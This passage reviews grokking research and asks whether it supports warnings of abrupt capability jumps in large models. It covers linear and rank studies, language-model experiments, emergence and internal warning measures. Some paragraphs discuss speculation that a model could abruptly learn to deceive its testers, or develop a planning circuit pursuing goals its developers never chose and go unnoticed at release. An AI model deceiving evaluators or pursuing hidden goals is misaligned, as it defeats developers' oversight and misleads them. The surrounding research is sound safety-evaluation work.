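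In each account, a network can fit its training set quickly but learns the rule more slowly, and something continues to change the network after the fit is perfect. The reason the rule takes longer to learn can differ between set-ups.

### Grokking in a linear model

Grokking can occur even in ridge regression, which fits a linear formula with a penalty that acts as weight decay. *To Grok Grokking* (Xu, Vardi and Safran, 2026) proves that such a model can fit its training data early, do badly on new data for an arbitrarily long time, and then generalize.

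A two-weight model illustrates the idea. Suppose the prediction is w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, the true rule uses only x₁, and x₂ is zero in every training example. Training soon finds the right w₁, but the examples provide no information about w₂, which keeps its random starting value until weight decay shrinks it. Until then, the model makes wrong predictions on new examples in which x₂ isn't zero. The model in the proof has many more weights than training examples, so the training data leaves many directions in weight space undetermined, as it does w₂ here.

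When weight decay is small, it hardly affects the time needed to fit the training data, but the wait for generalization is inversely proportional to it. In the team's standard set-up, with 100 examples, 1,000 weights, a learning rate of 1 and a weight decay of 0.0001, their formula gives a wait of at least about 12,000 steps. Smaller initial weights also shorten the wait, and these relations held qualitatively in small nonlinear networks.

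This model changes gradually throughout training. In the simplest case, where the correct output is always zero, the test error shrinks at a roughly steady percentage rate set by weight decay. On a logarithmic time axis, this decline looks like a plateau followed by a steep drop. A late and apparently abrupt improvement can therefore occur without any phase change inside the model, although the circuits in arithmetic networks show that more than a gradual decline can occur there.

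Grokking can occur without weight decay, even in simple models. Gning and Dohmatob (2026), in *Statistical Vignettes on the Grokking Phenomenon*, analysed a model with one weak but perfectly reliable feature and many irrelevant ones. Without any weight decay, the model first fits much of the training data with the irrelevant features and learns the reliable one later. The weaker the reliable feature, the longer it takes to learn. Too much weight decay can stop the model from ever reaching 95% test accuracy, because it suppresses the weak feature too.

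### Does falling rank cause grokking?

Several teams have noticed that weight matrices become simpler around the time a network groks. They usually measure this by effective rank, roughly the number of independent directions in which a matrix acts strongly. *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks* (2026) suggests that weight decay pushes a network to generalize by favoring low-rank matrices.

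Mehendale and Chopra tested this idea in *Subspace Crystallization in Grokking* (October 2026). Their transformers all memorized the training set within 250 steps and reached 95% test accuracy between steps 6,500 and 21,000. Effective rank fell most steeply about 900 steps after a model reached 95%, however late it got there. *At-Grok Is Not Converged* (2026) also found that the fall comes after grokking, though the lag in its experiments was about 20,000 steps.

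Timing alone can't rule out that a smaller, earlier fall in rank affects generalization, so Mehendale and Chopra limited the rank of a matrix from the start of training. In one layer, they set limits of 32, 24 and 16, all above the 13 directions that the finished solution needs. None of the limits made the networks generalize sooner on average. Limiting the matrix that represents the input numbers stopped 15 of 20 runs from grokking.

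Limiting rank means writing the matrix as a product of two others, which by itself changes the speed of training. The researchers therefore compared each limited network with one written the same way but without the limit. A comparison with ordinary networks would have wrongly suggested that low rank helps. In these networks, falling rank is a sign of grokking, not its cause, and it comes too late to serve as a warning. Another measure, of how periodic the hidden units are, rose before generalization, but it rose just as reliably in networks that never generalized.

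### Images and synthetic facts

In *Deep Networks Always Grok and Here Is Why*, Humayun, Balestriero and Baraniuk (2024) looked for late improvement in ordinary image classifiers, without the enlarged initial weights used in *Omnigrok*. They tested the networks on adversarial images, which contain small changes designed to cause mistakes. Accuracy on these images rose long after the networks had fitted their training sets, and sometimes long after they had learned to classify ordinary new images. The researchers call this delayed robustness. It extends grokking to more realistic networks partly by measuring accuracy on adversarial images instead of ordinary ones, so it doesn't show that accuracy on ordinary images usually improves late.

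In *Grokked Transformers Are Implicit Reasoners*, Wang, Yue and colleagues (2024) replaced arithmetic with invented facts. They trained transformers on single facts and on some of the conclusions that follow from combining two of them, such as who employs a certain person's mother. The networks drew unseen conclusions correctly only long after they had fitted the training set. The delay depended mainly on the ratio of conclusions to single facts, and much less on the total amount of data. Adding more facts does not help unless the training set also shows how to combine them, which complicates the idea of a critical dataset size. Even after grokking, the networks could not combine facts that had never been part of any training conclusion, although they passed the equivalent test when the task was to compare two quantities.

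## Does grokking support warnings of abrupt capability jumps in large models?

In August 2022, Neel Nanda and Tom Lieberum made the best-known case for treating this research as a warning, in their LessWrong write-up of the modular addition work. Their argument was about phase changes, which are rapid improvements in one capability over a short stretch of training. They thought grokking itself was probably irrelevant to large language models, which train on so much text that examples rarely repeat.

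In their small experiments, networks went through phase changes even with plenty of training data. A network learning to add five-digit numbers went through a separate phase change for each digit of the answer. When they cut the training set to 700 examples and added weight decay, the network grokked the task. Their explanation was that the parts of a circuit are useful only together. While all the parts are poorly developed, improving one hardly lowers the loss, so training improves each part only slowly. As the parts improve, they make each other more useful and progress accelerates. A large model learns many circuits at different times, so its overall loss could fall smoothly even if each capability arrived abruptly.

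If dangerous capabilities develop abruptly, developers may get no warning. If a model deceived people clumsily before it learned to do it well, developers would have a chance to notice. But a model could instead go from not trying to deceive anyone to deceiving expertly between two tests. Nanda and Lieberum called this highly speculative, and noted that deception might depend on many circuits, in which case it could still develop gradually.

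A later LessWrong post extended the idea to a hypothetical network that has memorized the best action for every situation in its training. A circuit that makes plans might do the same job more simply, so weight decay would favour it. The circuit could come to control the network's behaviour while pursuing goals that the developers never chose, and the developers might release the model without noticing. Lawrence Chan, who worked with Nanda on the progress measures, replied that the grokking research doesn't supply a mechanism for this, because its set-ups differ materially from the training of language models. Chan concluded more modestly that simple general solutions often exist but need many parts of a network to line up.

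The post also said that bigger models grok faster and more strongly. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) found a less simple relationship between size and grokking. In its arithmetic experiments, consistent grokking occurred in a narrower range of model sizes as the modulus grew. For the moduli 193, 197 and 199, no sampled size showed delayed generalization in all ten runs.

### Which warnings rely on grokking?

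Many warnings about sudden capabilities make little or no use of grokking. In *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety* (2021), Dan Hendrycks and colleagues cited the OpenAI workshop paper four months after that paper appeared. In a passage on hazardous capabilities, they described test performance that "spontaneously ascends from random chance to perfect generalization", without naming grokking or mentioning that the network was tiny. They also cited the arithmetic ability that appeared in larger GPT-3 models, and an image system whose users found after release that adding "generated by Unreal Engine" to a request improved the pictures. Neither of these examples involves delayed generalization, so their argument does not depend on grokking.

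Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* (2023) warns of "sudden, unpredictable changes" in large models and of dangerous failure modes that emerge suddenly, but never mentions grokking. *Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models* (2024) cites grokking research as a possible remedy, because if progress measures can track grokking, similar measures might track the abilities of large models.

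Other papers link grokking directly to abrupt capability jumps in large models. *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025) uses grokking to argue that nobody can calculate sudden jumps in advance. *Global Low-Rank, Local Full-Rank* (2026) suggests that a large model's capability may depend on many weight matrices at once, and so seem absent until all of them align. Both arguments need evidence that large models behave like the small ones.

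### Do language models grok?

Li, Fan and Zhou (2025), in *Grokking in LLM Pretraining?*, looked for grokking in OLMoE, an open language model with 7 billion parameters. They used ten evenly spaced checkpoints, copies of the model saved during training. In each of four subject areas, they took 10,000 samples of training text and 10,000 benchmark questions. They counted a text as memorized once the model's loss on it was low and stayed close to its final value. Before testing each checkpoint on the benchmarks, they fine-tuned it lightly so it could follow instructions.

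The researchers found no global grokking, in which a model fits most of its training data and then improves on most test questions together. They did report what they call local grokking. They grouped texts by when the model memorized them, and questions by when the model began to consistently answer them correctly, then matched groups with similar content. In four matched pairs from mathematics, accuracy on the questions rose well after the loss on the texts had levelled off. The delay was longer for texts that the model memorized later.

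Much of the sharpness comes from grouping questions by the checkpoint at which the model first became consistently correct on them. The model must have got each of those questions wrong at the checkpoint before, so each group will show a jump even if accuracy on the whole benchmark rises gradually. The team also concentrated on questions that the model ended up answering correctly. With only ten checkpoints, they could not distinguish a change that took a tenth of the training run from a much faster one.

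"Memorization" also has a different meaning here. OLMoE trains on most of its text about once, and Li and colleagues acknowledge that its loss can be low on text it hasn't trained on yet, which would count as generalization in the original grokking experiments. The benchmark questions are also a different task from predicting the training text, whereas the OpenAI team tested its network on missing cells of the same table. The study is good evidence that some skills keep improving after the loss on related text has settled, but much weaker evidence that the model memorizes first and learns a rule later.

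Muckatira, Shivagunde and colleagues (2026), in *A Pre-Training Analogue of Grokking in Language Models*, criticize the OLMoE study for having no validation split and for fine-tuning before testing, which makes it unclear whether the gains came from the original training. They trained their own models, with 35 to 130 million parameters, on web text for 2,000 steps. They tested the models on pairs of sentences, one grammatical and one not, and split the pairs by whether the key phrase from either sentence had appeared word for word in the training text.

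On five of six eligible grammar tests, the models reached 80% accuracy on pairs with familiar phrases before they reached it on the other pairs. Guessing would score 50%. The team compared the lags with those from 1,000 random splits of the same sizes and found that they were unlikely to be due to chance.

This design is closer to the original comparison, but it has limits. The team selected tests that were neither too easy nor too hard for the 2,000 steps, so the result doesn't show how common such lags are. Phrases that occur in the training text probably also contain more common words, which could make them easier without any memorization, and the random splits don't rule that out. Learning familiar phrases earlier is also a much milder effect than scoring perfectly on the training data while performing at chance on everything else.

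In *Too Big to Think*, Barron and White (2025) trained a transformer with 10.6 million parameters on single-digit addition and subtraction, leaving out the four problems that combine 5 and 7. The model had not generalized to those four after 1.5 million iterations, although a model with fewer than 1,500 parameters solved them all. This is weak evidence against grokking in larger models, because it comes from one long run and four test problems, and because some of the OpenAI team's much smaller networks never generalized either.

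Jeffares and van der Schaar (2025), in *Not All Explanations for Deep Learning Phenomena Are Equally Valuable*, argue that grokking is not a practical concern in training frontier models, and that attempts to observe the standard effect in realistic settings have failed. They still consider it useful for testing broader theories of how networks learn. In a November 2026 survey, *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues similarly write that grokking occurs almost exclusively in narrow settings, though general-purpose language models have shown similar behaviour. They add that no study has shown that quantitative results on grokking carry over to large-scale training.

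*Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) points out that high-quality text is running out and suggests that training for much longer on the same data might produce grokking. That would weaken Nanda and Lieberum's reason for thinking grokking irrelevant, but this is still a conjecture.

### Are the jumps real?

Large models might still gain capabilities abruptly without grokking. In 2022, Wei and colleagues listed many emergent abilities, which seem absent in smaller models and present in larger ones. *Scaling Trends for Multi-Hop Contextual Reasoning in Mid-Scale Language Models* (2026) lists multi-digit arithmetic and unscrambling words among their examples. According to the same paper, Ganguli and colleagues warned that dangerous capabilities might appear suddenly as models grow, and Schaeffer and colleagues raised the main objection in 2023. They argued that some of these jumps come from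 how researchers score answers, and disappear with a continuous measure.

Suppose an answer has ten tokens (words or pieces of words) and counts as correct only if all ten are right. If errors are independent, the chance of a correct answer is the accuracy per token raised to the tenth power. The last column of the table gives the total loss on the answer if the model assigns each right token a probability equal to the accuracy per token.

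| Accuracy per token | Whole answer correct | Loss on the answer |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.1% | 6.9 |
| 80% | 11% | 2.2 |
| 90% | 35% | 1.1 |
| 95% | 60% | 0.5 |
| 99% | 90% | 0.1 |

Scoring only whole answers shows little progress until accuracy per token reaches 80%, after which the share of correct answers rises steeply to 90%. The loss has already fallen by two thirds when that rise begins. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes the general pattern, in which smooth progress can look like a sudden jump when a benchmark turns a continuous score into pass or fail.

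This objection concerns how predictable a jump is, but even a predictable jump can have serious consequences. If an attack on a computer system needs ten correct steps in a row, a model that usually fails at one of them is much less dangerous than one that usually completes all ten. A developer who tracks the accuracy of individual steps has a better chance of predicting the change.

Scoring does not explain every jump. *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (Baherwani, Chen and colleagues, 2026) studied Pythia, a family of open language models, at five sizes from 14 to 410 million parameters, with ten training runs at each size that differed in their random starting weights. When the task was to continue a repeated sequence of numbers, the probability that a model gave to the right token, a continuous measure, stayed very low and then jumped between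 two checkpoints. Most checkpoints were 1,000 steps apart in runs of 143,000 steps, so such a jump can take less than 1% of training. That is much more abrupt than in the OpenAI team's headline run, where the climb took most of the training time.

A plot of probability can still hide early progress, because a rise from 0.01% to 1% is barely visible even though it halves the loss. But the team also tested the cause of the jump by copying up to 16 attention patterns from the first checkpoint that could do the task into the checkpoint before it. This recovered most of the improvement, which suggests that the model learned which parts of the text to attend to between those two checkpoints. The result covers a few simple tasks in small models, and the main tests used a single example of each task.

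Barez and colleagues conclude that the choice of measure explains some reported jumps but not all, since other studies have found sharp changes in continuous measures. They say it is still unclear which jumps in behaviour reflect real changes in a model's mechanisms. Even a real jump in behaviour may come from gradual changes inside the model. In one controlled experiment they cite, many attention heads (the parts of a transformer that gather information from earlier tokens) improved gradually, and their combined effect produced a sharp transition.

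A jump across many capabilities would be harder to manage than a jump on one task, but there is less evidence for it. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), from Google DeepMind, argues that general capabilities tend not to show large, sudden jumps. On most tasks where researchers have reported emergence, the improvement was no more than 50 percentage points. An improvement of that size could still matter if the task is dangerous.

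### Where the comparison breaks down

Schaeffer and colleagues' objection depends on finding a continuous measure that improves early. Test loss in modular addition is also continuous, but it stayed high while the rotation circuit formed. Grokking can therefore be harder to anticipate than a jump that comes from pass-or-fail scoring.

Jeffares and van der Schaar note that Kumar and colleagues found grokking less striking in plots of loss than in plots of accuracy. In the simplest linear model that groks, the test error falls at a steady percentage rate throughout. So watching the loss would give warning of grokking in some networks but not in others.

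Emergence also usually refers to a comparison between finished models of different sizes, whereas grokking happens within one training run. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* points out that a gradual trend can look like a jump if researchers test only five models across a huge range of sizes. The same problem affects comparisons between one commercial model and its successor, which may differ in size, training data, training methods and access to tools. A large difference in their scores matters for safety, but it doesn't show that either model gained the ability abruptly during training.

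The Pythia experiments suggest how the two kinds of jump might be connected. Larger models learned each task earlier on average, and some of the smallest never learned it before training ended. If every model trains for the same number of steps, an ability can therefore seem to appear at a certain size. Near that size, the random starting weights partly determine whether a particular model has it. This connection does not require a model to memorize anything first.

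### What can a flat score hide?

A low test score can mean that a model is nowhere near having a capability, but the model can also make partial progress without its score improving, as happened in modular addition. Nobody has shown that this happens with dangerous capabilities in large models.

A more ordinary problem is that testers may fail to draw out what a model can do. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) states that most risk evaluations tend to underestimate the worst case, and that established methods can't provide high confidence about worst-case risks. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) says that even developers often struggle to predict how models will acquire new capabilities. These concerns apply whether capabilities develop abruptly or smoothly.

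Evaluators can improve their tests without knowing anything about a model's circuits. They can give credit for partial success, test checkpoints more often, and fine-tune a model on a task to see whether it is close to acquiring the ability. Snell and colleagues (2024), as described by Barez and colleagues, found that fine-tuning makes an ability appear in less capable models than it otherwise would. By measuring how this shift depends on the amount of fine-tuning data, they could predict from small models whether an ability would appear in models trained with up to four times as much computing power. This method gives some advance warning, but only for abilities that someone has thought to test.

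### Can internal measures warn in advance?

Li and colleagues propose two internal measures for models like OLMoE, which send each input through a selection of sub-networks called experts. One measures how similar the routes of different inputs are, and the other how smoothly an input's route runs from layer to layer. Their correlations with benchmark accuracy had absolute values between 0.92 and 0.99 in all four subject areas. Training loss had almost no correlation with accuracy in mathematics and code.

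But the team calculated these correlations only from checkpoints after accuracy had begun its sustained rise, so the correlations show that the measures tracked an improvement already under way. Also, with ten checkpoints at most, two quantities that each move steadily in one direction will correlate strongly even if neither affects the other.

There is better evidence that a model's internals can change before its measured performance does. Barez and colleagues cite a study in which attention patterns that follow sentence structure formed before a model improved on a grammar benchmark. In another, circuits for recalling facts formed while factual knowledge had plateaued. In nearly all such work, however, researchers analysed the finished model and then looked back through its checkpoints, as Nanda and colleagues did with modular addition. The survey holds that these signals need to predict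 changes in advance before anyone can rely on them.

*A Review of Developmental Interpretability in Large Language Models* (2025) expresses the hope that training loss could serve as a simpler signal, with certain kinds of ability tending to appear at particular levels. Developers already record training loss, so using it would take little extra work. The near-zero correlations for mathematics and code in OLMoE are a reason for caution, although they come from one model late in its training.

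Having to work backwards from a finished model to build a measure is a particular problem for dangerous capabilities, because developers most need a warning about the first model with such a capability. They would have to build the measure on earlier models or on a harmless, related ability, and hope that it still worked on the new model. Even two small networks trained on the same addition task may need different measures.
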